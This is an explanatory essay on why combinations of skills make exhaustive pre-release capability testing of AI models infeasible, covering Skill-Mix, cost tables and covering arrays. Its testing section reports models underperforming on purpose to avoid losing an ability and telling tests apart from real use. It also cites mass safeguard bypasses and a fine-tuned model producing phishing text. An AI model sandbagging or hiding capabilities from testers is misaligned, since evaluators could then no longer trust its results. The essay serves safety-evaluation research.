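# The combinatorial argument against exhaustive pre-release capability testing

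## Skills, combinations and tests before release

The combinatorial argument against exhaustive pre-release capability testing is that developers cannot rule out dangerous abilities in an AI model by testing every case before release. A model has thousands of skills, and a single task may require several of them together. There are too many possible combinations to test them all, and an untested one might let the model cause serious harm.

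*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) provides a harmless example of a combination. It asks chatbots to write very short texts that display several language skills at once. One prompt asks for at most two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and a modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). In the answer printed in the paper, the model wrote that if needles were the keys to crafting melodies, every perfect stitch would be a note in a symphony, and then moved on to birdsong and Mozart. The answer contains a metaphor and a red herring but no modus ponens, because the model never affirmed the "if" clause. A model may well know what each of the three is and still fail to fit them into two sentences.

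### Skills and capabilities

In this argument, a skill is an ability that a tester can name and test on its own, such as reading a map or writing a database query. A *k*-way combination is a set of *k* different skills that one task requires together, so the sewing prompt requires a three-way combination. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, treat such sets as "composite skills". Their mathematical model implies that a language model can become competent at combinations that its training text never demonstrated.

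Yu and colleagues estimated that when GPT-4, the strongest model in their test, correctly combined five skills, at least a third of its answers mixed skills and topic in a way that did not appear in its training text. They based the estimate on probability calculations because developers rarely release training text. If the estimate is roughly right, a tester cannot list everything a model can do by reading its training text.

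Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, define a capability over a whole family of tasks. The capability to add, for example, covers every pair of numbers, though a test includes only some of them. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present when average performance over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up when the wording changes slightly. A capability may depend on one skill or on many together.

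A hazardous capability is an ability that could cause or substantially assist serious harm. It can consist entirely of skills that don't look hazardous on their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that several moderate abilities, such as planning, communication and technical execution, may be enough for effective action inside a suitable workflow. The combinatorial argument depends on this possibility, because if every hazardous capability contained a skill that looked hazardous by itself, testers would only need to check each skill separately.

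In current writing about AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, "skill" can also mean a package of instructions and code that a user installs. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines 1,520 such packages from the ClawHub collection, and *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that vetting packages one at a time cannot guarantee that two are safe together, because some sequences of actions need both. This reasoning has the same form as the combinatorial argument. But installable skills are separate files that anyone can count and read, while a model's learned skills have no such boundaries, so their number depends partly on how finely the tester divides them.

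What a model can do also differs from what it tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a model that must choose the pot with more money, where the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $200. A model that takes the red pot may count perfectly well but be biased towards red. The researchers argue that more capability always helps with a task, whereas too much or too little of a tendency such as caution can do damage. Safety testers measure both capability and propensity. Shevlane and colleagues (2023), in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, call tests for dangerous abilities "dangerous capability evaluations" and tests for the propensity to use them harmfully "alignment evaluations".

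The combinatorial argument is about what a model is able to do. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is valuable, but it is weak evidence about what a determined user could get out of the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems.

### A capability test from start to finish

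*Skill-Mix* also shows how a capability test runs, although it tested nothing dangerous and used models that were already public. The first step is to choose tasks. Yu and colleagues collected 101 language skills from textbooks on logic, rhetoric and related subjects, along with 100 uncommon topics, then drew *k* skills and one topic at random for each test. They published only ten skills and ten topics so that developers could not train models to the test. Someone testing for hazardous capabilities would normally start with a threat model, which describes who could cause a given harm and by which steps, and then choose tasks that stand in for those steps.

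Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that a tester uses to bring out a model's best performance. Yu and colleagues gave the model a definition and an example of every skill, then let it review and improve its first answer. The second answer was sometimes much better. The standard is higher for hazardous capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation that matches what a potential misuser could achieve. Its examples include more computing time per answer, added tools, fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it keep notes or work through a task in stages).

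The tester then runs the model many times. A single failure can come from chance variation in the output, ambiguous wording or a program that misread the answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats it as an observation, not yet a diagnosis. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of a teaching text by a French AI safety centre, cites research in which trivial changes to the layout of a prompt shifted performance by up to 76 percent. Yu and colleagues found that a few hundred runs gave a reliable estimate of how well a model combines *k* skills. This estimate is an average over randomly drawn combinations, most of which were never tested, and it does not show how the model would do on any particular one.

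In the sewing example, an answer earns a point for each skill it correctly displays, and further points for keeping to the topic, making sense and staying within two sentences. Yu and colleagues used language models to grade the answers, and people checked a sample.

Last, the tester compares the result with a threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has committed to act. *Skill-Mix* has no threshold, since no decision depends on whether a model can write a metaphor about sewing. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" are "thresholds at which models may pose heightened risk without additional mitigation" (quoted in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, 2025). An example safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also calls for a safety margin, which makes sense if tests are more likely to understate an ability than to overstate it.

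The comparison is not always conclusive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Much of the uncertainty in capability testing comes from the weakness of negative results. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the test did not bring it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. *The Master Key Hypothesis* similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only by further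 training.

The gap between the two can be very wide. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play grew long. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the same model scored 38.3%.

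OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has since measured a larger gap on a later model and a separate set of games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, at its low reasoning effort setting, scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with one that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the fairer way to compare models from different companies, and for that purpose it may be. However, a safety tester wants to know the most the model can do, and the 17.5% would have been badly misleading.

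Even with good prompting and a good harness, a test can give a false negative. The model may refuse, so *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test dangerous capabilities before they add safety measures, and again afterwards to see whether the measures work. Some models have also underperformed on purpose. CeSIA describes experiments in which leading models did badly at arithmetic after learning that a high score would lead the developers to remove that ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

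### Three questions about hazardous combinations

Suppose a tester has a list of combinations, each of which either gives a model a hazardous capability or does not. The tester may ask whether any combination is hazardous, how common the hazardous ones are, or which ones they are. People often confuse these questions, but each requires different evidence.

One confirmed success is enough to show that a hazardous combination exists, but ruling out all such combinations requires either testing every one or making a sound inference about those left untested. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* gives the example of testing whether a model can lie. If the model lies in one of a hundred tests, the tester has strong evidence that it can lie, but if it lies in none, the tester knows only that it did not lie in those hundred situations.

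A tester can estimate the prevalence of hazardous combinations from a sample, as a pollster does. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) recast the release decision in these terms. They accept that a developer may never observe every way a system can fail, and ask how probable it is that the next use will produce a kind of failure not yet seen.

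Even if only one combination in 100,000 is hazardous, a list of a million contains ten, and a malicious user needs only one. Li and colleagues also weight tasks by how often they will come up once the system is in use. This is the natural weighting for ordinary accidents, but it suits deliberate misuse less well, because a person who wants to do harm will look for tasks that ordinary users never set.

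To guard against hazardous combinations, a developer needs to know which ones they are. An estimate of prevalence is not enough, because a tester could have good reason to think that about ten hazards are on the list without being able to name one. A tester who finds ten hazards by searching where they seemed likely also cannot infer the total from that count.

Wu and colleagues make the difference precise. Let μ(*t*) be a model's average score on task *t*, where a harmful success scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Whether a hazard exists depends on the largest value of μ(*t*) across all tasks, which they call the worst-case risk. How common hazards are depends on how many values are high. To identify which tasks are hazardous, the tester needs the full list of values, called the risk profile.

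### What "exhaustive" means in the argument

The combinatorial argument concerns whether a capability exists, and in particular the conclusion that it does not. CeSIA argues that when one model can plan, another has access to information and the system around them has permission to use tools, the whole may carry a risk that none of the parts carries alone, and that this combinatorial complexity "makes comprehensive testing fundamentally intractable". CeSIA is writing about interacting systems, but the reasoning also applies to the skills of a single model. Its suggestion that testers might explore only 0.001% of the possibilities is illustrative and not based on measurement.

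CeSIA's objection is that the list of things to test is too long to finish. The Centre for Future Generations raises a different and in one way deeper problem, that nobody has such a list. It compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who do not know how many eggs there are.

*Security practices in AI development* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with ordinary software, where the possible paths through a program quickly become too many to test. The Singapore Consensus makes the more modest claim that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Better elicitation might make tests sufficient for a given capability, but it would not reduce the number of combinations.

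Exhaustive testing means testing every combination in a stated space. *TestifAI* (2026) uses the word in much the same way for deep-learning systems, where exhaustive testing would mean trying every combination of disturbances to the input. For a model's skills, stating the space means giving a list of skills and a largest value of *k*. A tester who has tried every pair from a list of fifty skills has tested the pairs exhaustively, but has not tested any triples or any skill missing from the list. Each combination also needs elicitation and repeated runs, so one run per pair would not be enough.

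The argument rules out only exhaustive testing. By itself, it does not settle how much a tester can infer about the untried combinations from the tried ones.

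## How fast the combinations outrun a testing budget

The number of combinations depends on the length of the tester's skill list, *N*, and on the number of skills that a task needs at once, *k*. A tester who builds one combination has *N* choices for the first skill, *N* − 1 for the second, and so on down to *N* − *k* + 1 for the last. Multiplying these choices together counts every set more than once, because map reading plus database queries is the same pair as database queries plus map reading. A set of *k* skills has *k*! possible orders, where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. Dividing by *k*! removes the duplicates, so the number of *k*-way combinations is

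*N*! / (*k*! (*N* − *k*)!)

For a list of 1,000 skills, the formula gives these numbers:

| Skills needed at once (*k*) | Combinations | If order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 999,000 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 997,002,000 |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | about 994 billion |
| 5 | 8,250,291,250,200 | about 990 trillion |

A list of 1,000 skills has about 333 times as many triples as pairs, 249 times as many sets of four as triples, and 199 times as many sets of five as sets of four. Doubling the list to 2,000 skills multiplies the pairs by about four, the triples by about eight, and the sets of five by about 32.

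Order often matters, because a later step in a task uses the result of an earlier one. In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) built Skill²-Bench, a benchmark of such tasks, including a mathematical derivation whose result feeds into a schedule. They wanted to know how much harder a skill becomes when it follows another, and they treat switching from A to B separately from switching from B to A. Their 558 skills form about 310,000 ordered pairs, which they say were infeasible to measure in full on their budget. Instead, they made about 10,000 measurements, testing each skill against nine broad subject areas in both directions, and used these to estimate the results for the pairs.

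Tools and context multiply the count again. If a model has ten optional tools, a user can switch on any of 1,024 sets of them, which turns 499,500 skill pairs into about 511 million situations. *Skill-Mix* adds a topic to every combination. Its 101 skills yield about 79 million sets of five, and its 100 topics raise that to 7.9 billion possible prompts. Yu and colleagues used 100 of these for their main five-skill test. These multipliers probably overstate the problem, because most tools are useless for most tasks, and writing a metaphor about gardening is hardly a different ability from writing one about sewing. But a tester who ignores tools, topics and order still faces the counts in the middle column of the table.

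### What a testing budget buys

Actual test suites are far smaller. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 open mathematical conjectures for models to prove or disprove, with a budget of $300 per conjecture. According to Epoch AI (2026), which runs the benchmark, a model gets one attempt per problem and up to 72 hours of working time. A model that spent the maximum on every problem would cost $20,400 to test. Skill²-Bench has 300 test tasks, which He and colleagues gave to each model four times.

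*FrontierMath Erdős* provides a public price for one long, difficult attempt by a current model, though the work is unrelated to hazards. The table below shows the costs for 1,000 skills at $300 a test. Its last column shows the longest skill list a tester could cover completely with $10 million.

| Skills needed at once (*k*) | Cost of testing every combination once | Longest list that $10 million covers |
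|---|---|---|
| 2 | about $150 million | 258 skills |
| 3 | about $50 billion | 59 skills |
| 4 | about $12.4 trillion | 31 skills |
| 5 | about $2.5 quadrillion | 22 skills |

A large developer could conceivably pay the $150 million needed to test every pair once. Three runs of each pair would cost $450 million. Testing every triple would cost too much. Each additional skill multiplies the number of combinations by about 200 or more, so a hundredfold fall in price would not cover the cost of adding even one skill to each combination. At $3 a test, all the triples would still cost about $500 million and all the fours about $124 billion.

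Some hazards cost much more than $300 to test for. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, a July 2026 Axios article, describes a request to EquiStamp, which evaluates AI models, for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity benchmark. The models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. If every pair of skills needed its own $50,000 flaw, the flaws alone would cost $25 billion.

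If each of the 499,500 pairs took the full 72 hours, the tests would take about 4,100 years of running time, and finishing them in two weeks would require about 107,000 simultaneous runs. Outside testers have far less access than that. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks, and that they often share a single connection and reach its request limit before they can finish a large evaluation. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them. The article relies on testers' accounts of their own working conditions. A developer's internal team has freer access but the same number of combinations to test.

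### The argument in six premises

Large numbers do not show by themselves that testing fails. A bridge engineer does not try every possible arrangement of lorries. The combinatorial argument needs six premises to get from the count to its conclusion:

1. A capable model has thousands of skills.
2. A hazardous capability may need several skills at once.
3. A model may succeed at a combination that nobody has tested.
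4. The result for one combination is no evidence about any other.
5. One test covers one combination.
6. Assurance that a model has no hazardous capability requires checking every combination.

If a model has a thousand skills and nothing else on the list is true, the tester's job is easy, because testing each skill once costs $300,000. If a hazard may also require several skills at once, testing skills one at a time can miss it, so the tester has to consider the sets of skills in the table. That might still be manageable if models could only repeat combinations from their training. But if a model may also succeed at new combinations, the tester can't rule out the ones absent from its training.

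The remaining premises concern testing, not the model. If one result is no evidence about another, a million safe results leave every untested combination as uncertain as before. If each test covers only one combination, testing them all takes as many tests as there are combinations. If assurance requires testing them all, no developer can obtain it for combinations of three, let alone five. The conclusion follows if all six premises are true.

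The first premise, that models have many individual skills, is the least controversial. Arora and Goyal write in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that scholars have named thousands of skills and that models have undoubtedly discovered many more that have no name. Skill²-Bench lists 558 skills in nine areas, only 46 of them for all of coding.

The fourth premise is much stronger than a careful proponent needs. A proponent could claim only that one result does not *settle* another, which would still mean that a tester could never be certain about an untested combination. But this weaker premise leaves open how much confidence a tester can gain by predicting some results from others. The fifth is also doubtful as a general rule, because one well-designed test can exercise many combinations. The sixth confuses two things, unless every combination might cause serious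 harm.

The third premise is different, because researchers have tested it directly.

### Whether untested combinations work

A combination can be new to the tester or new to the model. If the training text contains a combination, the model's ability to do it is unsurprising, whether or not a tester has tried it. *Skill-Mix* aimed to test the more interesting case of combinations that were absent from the training text.

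Yu and colleagues limited each answer to *k* − 1 sentences so that the model could not give each skill its own sentence. For each prompt they collected three answers, had a grading model mark each answer three times, and kept the best result. Full marks meant earning every available point. The task is hard for people too, and the researchers took more than seven minutes on average to write an answer with four skills.

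The table shows how often GPT-4 earned full marks, in percent, under different ways of scoring:

| Scoring | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as grader | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat as grader | 90 | 87 | 57 | 63 | 27 |
| GPT-4 as grader, no point for a skill that the answer names | 91 | 63 | 45 | 24 | 19 |
| The same, without common skills | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |

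The LLaMA-2 grades come from only 30 prompts for each *k*, which may explain why five skills look easier than four. No other model came close to GPT-4. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 4% at five skills under the most lenient GPT-4 grading. GPT-4's failures were often near misses, since its answers at five and six skills earned about 85% of the skill points on average.

To estimate how many of these successes were new to the model, Yu and colleagues removed 17 skills that are common in web text. They then estimated that an average remaining skill appears in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%, and that the training text has at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently of one another, the expected number of sentences that contain five given skills and a given topic is at most

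0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

So at most about 7% of the five-skill prompts had a match in the training text, and GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every prompt that had a match, more than a third of its successes were on combinations not in the training text. At six skills, the share with a match falls to 0.1% and the success rate is 8%, so nearly all the successes should be new.

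The five-skill estimate is fragile. Yu and colleagues checked the independence assumption only for pairs of skills, and they used a public collection of text in place of GPT-4's secret training data. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, estimate the share with a match at 11% for a corpus of two trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and note that GPT-4 may have trained on more. That share is only one percentage point below the success rate of 12%. The six-skill estimate still holds easily after the same correction, but it depends on very few answers. Removing the common skills probably left about 30 of the 100 six-skill prompts, so 8% would mean two or three successes. A few are enough for the third premise, which claims only that an untried combination *may* work.

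*Skill-Mix* builds on a theory that Arora and Goyal published a few months earlier. They treat language as many short pieces of text, each requiring several randomly chosen skills to understand. A model's competence at a skill is the share of test questions it answers correctly about pieces requiring that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is the same share for pieces requiring both.

The theory then draws on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text decline as the model and its training data grow. Some error is unavoidable because nobody can predict every next word, but a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves the rest. Suppose we join the pieces of text in pairs. Each double piece offers twice as many chances to go wrong, so the larger model fails on double pieces about as often as the smaller model failed on single ones. Each double piece also needs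 twice as many skills, which can be grouped into pairs. The theory therefore guarantees that the larger model is at least as competent at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase extends this to groups of four skills.

As combinations multiply, they soon far outnumber the texts a model trained on. A list of 10,000 skills has about 416 trillion combinations of four, so a model that is competent at even a tenth of them must have learned many that it never saw in training.

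The theory makes strong assumptions. It treats skills as randomly mixed in text, although real texts on one subject tend to need the same skills. It also assumes that a model's mistakes on questions closely follow its mistakes in predicting words. Its guarantees apply to most combinations but not to any particular one, and they concern understanding text, whereas *Skill-Mix* tests writing. GPT-4's results agree with the theory but don't confirm its details.

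Zhao and colleagues asked whether a weaker model could learn to combine skills from examples. They split the 101 skills by type, using 53 literary and rhetorical skills for training and holding back 48 others, such as logic, common sense and theory of mind (working out what other people think). GPT-4 wrote the examples, and the researchers kept 13,957 that earned full marks. The single-skill examples drew on the whole list, but the examples combining two or three skills used only the training skills. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and tested them on combinations of the held-back skills.

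LLaMA-2's success rate on combinations of three skills rose from 4% to 37%, and Mistral's from 8% to 49%. The models also improved on combinations of four and five skills, which were not in the examples. Mistral went from 1% to 26% on fours and from 1% to 13% on fives. LLaMA-2 improved less, reaching 9% on fours and 2% on fives. When the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2 only on single skills, its success with single training skills rose from 52% to 87%, but it did no better at combining them. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a general ability to combine skills, a kind of "meta-skill".

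GPT-4 wrote the examples and graded the answers, which could have inflated the scores, but the pattern held when Claude 3 Opus regraded them. A more serious limit is that all 101 skills are language skills, which the researchers describe as closely related. They also lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds. Even so, the experiment suggests that a model's failure to combine skills should not reassure a tester, because training on about 14,000 short texts was enough to change that result.

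An appendix to the same work contains two mildly harmful combinations. The fine-tuned LLaMA-2 wrote a social media post that used false expertise to attack a shop's organic produce. It also wrote a phishing message in which a self-described "Sushi Master" urges the reader to click a link, although the printed prompt asked for a message about knitting. The original model fulfilled neither request. Two examples are weak evidence, particularly because fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse, but the phishing message does show that ordinary skills can combine into something a scammer could use.

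### Newer results

All of this is now history, since GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 date from 2023. The closest recent equivalent is Skill²-Bench, which He and colleagues published in August 2026. Its tasks have two to ten steps. Each step needs a different skill from the one before and depends on earlier answers. The table compares average accuracy in five subject areas when a question stood in a single-skill task and when it was one step of a mixed task:

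| Model | Single skill | Mixed skills |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (small, open-source) | 28.4% | 15.8% |

The leading models lose only about five percentage points when they have to switch between skills. Planning scores fall more, from 58.2% to 44.5% for GPT-5.5. These were not the newest models in autumn 2026, when Adamczewski and Bloom were already testing GPT-6 Astra.

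The scores are averages over steps, so they overstate how well the models would do at any task where every step has to succeed. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, a model would complete five steps in a row about 17% of the time and ten steps about 3% of the time. Those rates are low, but an attacker can try again. Training with about 9,000 mixed-skill examples and a reward for choosing the right sequence of skills also raised the benchmark score of a version of the small Qwen model from 34.4% to 68.4%.

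Other recent work is less favourable to the premise. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave a model new skills through artificial "words", strings of numbers that they optimised and inserted into a prompt. They report that a model can combine skills it acquired separately this way, including on *Skill-Mix*. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) repeated part of that work and found that success depended heavily on the order of the skills. They worked together 44.0% to 89.8% of the time in one order, but only 12.5% to 13.6% in the other.

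Most of the new experiments used operations on strings of digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. Models that performed each operation well on its own usually failed when they had to do both in a single prompt, and no model's average success rate exceeded 7.6%. When the researchers let the model write down the first result and then gave it back in a second prompt, success rose to between 88.2% and 100%.

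The models were small, with at most seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and models don't normally acquire skills through artificial words. The same digit skills combined well with operations the model had learned in the ordinary way. The experiment therefore shows that a model with two skills may not be able to combine them, but not that skills in general fail to combine. It also shows that a tester who tries a pair in one prompt may miss an ability that appears over two prompts.

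Combining old skills does not readily supply a missing one, and this limit works in the tester's favour. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training models on basic operations with data structures helped them little with a harder structure that required an operation they had not learned, splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension.

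The third premise therefore holds in the cautious form the argument uses. Models can succeed at combinations new to them, and the best ones lose little accuracy when a task mixes skills. It is much harder to predict how often a particular untried combination will work.

### How finely to divide skills

A critic can object that these numbers depend on how the tester chose to list the skills. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 skills into 100 groups of ten and calls each group a skill. The number of pairs falls from 499,500 to 4,950, the number of triples from 166 million to 161,700, and the number of five-skill combinations from 8.25 trillion to about 75 million. At $300 a test, testing all the triples would now cost about $49 million. The model has not changed, so the critic concludes that the original count did not measure its danger.

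The critic can find many examples in actual skill lists. To make their list, He and colleagues had a language model label each question with three to five skills, used software to cluster similar labels, and reviewed the clusters by hand to keep the skills at a comparable level of detail. The list still includes "Chinese Chess Knight Movement" and "Medal Distribution Rules" alongside "Combinatorial Math", and "Critical Thinking" appears under both science and logic. It has 186 skills for mathematics and 14 for logic, a difference that surely reflects the source questions and the labelling more than the structure of any model.

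The best reply is that merging skills shortens the list without removing any tasks. Pairing one merged group of ten skills with another covers 100 pairs of the original skills. A tester who tries one of these and marks the whole pair of groups as tested is assuming that the other 99 would have turned out the same way. Sometimes this is reasonable. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) arranges skills by how closely they are related and treats combinations from one narrow region as largely redundant when generating training examples. But the assumption needs evidence about the model, which merging skills does not provide.

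The evidence often counts against treating skills as interchangeable, even when they perform the same operation. Removing the 17 most common *Skill-Mix* skills cut GPT-4's success with five skills from 24% to 12%, although all the skills could be grouped as "language skills". In tests by Zhao and colleagues, before any fine-tuning, Mistral succeeded with 18% of pairs of literary and rhetorical skills and 48% of pairs from the other types. In an extreme case, *When Skills Fail to Compose* trained skills to work with particular partners, then replaced each partner with another that performed the same operation and worked well alone. The typical success rate dropped from 98.0% to 12.7% in one model and from 95.3% to 0.5% in another.

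In any division of skills, a tester may merge two if swapping one for the other never changes whether a combination succeeds, or does so too rarely to affect the decision at hand. Otherwise, merging them hides differences that matter. The same rule stops a proponent of the argument from inflating the count, because splitting one skill into ten that always succeed and fail together gives the tester nothing new to test.

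The reply saves the argument, but it makes the size of the problem depend on how far results carry over from one combination to another, so the first premise is no longer independent of the fourth. Nobody has measured how many groups of interchangeable skills a leading model has. If there were only 100 and no hazard needed more than three of them, a developer could test every combination once for about $50 million. If hazards needed five, testing every combination would cost about $23 billion.

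## Testing many combinations at once

The fifth premise, that one test covers one combination, is false for long tasks. A task that uses 20 skills contains 190 pairs of skills (20 × 19 / 2), 1,140 triples and 15,504 sets of five. If a model completes the task, all of these combinations worked, at least in that setting.

A list of 1,000 skills has 499,500 pairs, and a task that uses 20 skills covers only 190 of them. A tester therefore needs at least 2,629 tasks to cover every pair (499,500 / 190, rounded up). The table shows the same calculation for larger combinations, with the cost again based on $300 a task.

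| Skills needed at once | Combinations in one 20-skill task | Fewest tasks that could cover them all | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 2,629 | about $790,000 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 145,761 | about $44 million |
| 4 | 4,845 | about 8.5 million | about $2.6 billion |
| 5 | 15,504 | about 532 million | about $160 billion |

Testing the triples one at a time would cost about $50 billion. Testing many at once would cost $44 million, which a large developer could afford, but testing the fives would still be too expensive.

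The true figures are higher, because the division assumes that no combination appears in two tasks. Some repetition is unavoidable even for pairs. Each skill must be paired with 999 others, and one task pairs it with only 19, so it must appear in at least 53 tasks. This raises the minimum from 2,629 tasks to 2,650. A 20-skill task would probably also cost more than $300, and someone has to invent it. It is hard to think of a natural task that needs map reading, organic chemistry, metaphor and 17 other skills chosen only to cover untested combinations.

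### Covering arrays

Software testers have used this kind of overlap for decades. They describe a system by its factors, which are settings that each take one of several values. A covering array is a set of tests in which, for any *t* factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. The array below covers all pairs for a model with four optional tools.

| Test | Web search | Code execution | File access | Memory |
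|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | off | off | off | on |
| 3 | off | off | on | off |
| 4 | off | on | off | off |
| 5 | on | off | off | off |

Every pair of columns contains all four possibilities: both tools on, both off, and each one on without the other. Testing every on/off combination of the four tools would take 16 tests instead of five.

The pattern of ons and offs comes from Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, and the saving grows quickly with the number of switches. Six tests cover all pairs for ten switches, which have 1,024 settings. In general, *N* tests can cover all pairs for as many as

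(*N* − 1)! / (*m*! (*N* − 1 − *m*)!)

switches, where *m* is half of *N*, rounded up. Thirteen tests are enough for 792 switches and 14 are enough for 1,716, so 1,000 switches need only 14 tests.

The 14 tests are consistent with the 2,629 tasks in the first table because one test can turn on far more switches than one task can require skills. In the standard construction, every switch is on in seven of the 14 tests, so an average test has 500 switches on. If the switches stood for skills, an average task would require 500 skills at once. Turning on a tool takes no effort, and the model may never use it, but a task has to be written so that the model cannot finish without each skill. The number of skills that fit into one task therefore limits how much this method can reduce the number of tasks.

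Factors can also have more than two values. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) considers a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, giving 10²⁰ possible settings. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of the inputs, and each choice has 10,000 combinations of values, which makes 48,450,000 four-way combinations. But every test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations at once. If no combination appeared twice, 10,000 tests would cover them all. Some overlap is inevitable, so Kuhn and colleagues roughly estimate that 20,000 tests would be needed.

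Some values cannot be combined. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. One browser does not work with one of the networks under Linux, which leaves 34 of the 36 settings, and nine tests cover every allowed pair of values. Serra and colleagues point out that finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Testers can settle for a slightly larger array. For skills, the more serious problem is that many sets of 20 skills don't belong in any sensible task.

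### The interaction rule

Twenty thousand tests leave nearly all of the 10²⁰ combinations of settings untried. Whether this matters depends on how many inputs must combine to trigger a failure. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a microwave oven whose control module fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is set to 20 minutes. Any set of tests that covers all pairs of settings will trigger this failure, whatever the other settings are. By the same reasoning, if no failure in a system needs more than *t* conditions, covering all *t*-way combinations will trigger every failure.

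Several studies have counted how many conditions must combine to cause real failures. Wallace and Kuhn reviewed 15 years of American medical device recalls. Of the 342 recalls that involved software, 109 had enough detail to identify the cause of the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of these flaws. Three of the failures required more than two conditions, and none required more than four.

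Kuhn and Reilly looked at bug reports for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. More than 70% of the documented failures needed only one or two conditions to trigger them, and none needed more than six. Some reports did not make clear which conditions were necessary, and the researchers made cautious assumptions, so the highest counts may be too high. Kuhn and colleagues combined these results with 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data. Across all the software they reviewed, most failures needed only one condition, and none needed more than six.

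The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the interaction rule. Kacker and Kuhn (2016) likewise state in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that nobody had reported a failure involving more than six variables.

These are only the failures that somebody noticed and explained. A failure that needs ten conditions might occur once in a decade, and the engineers might never find its cause. Two-thirds of the medical recalls were excluded from the count for lack of detail, and they may well have included the most complicated ones.

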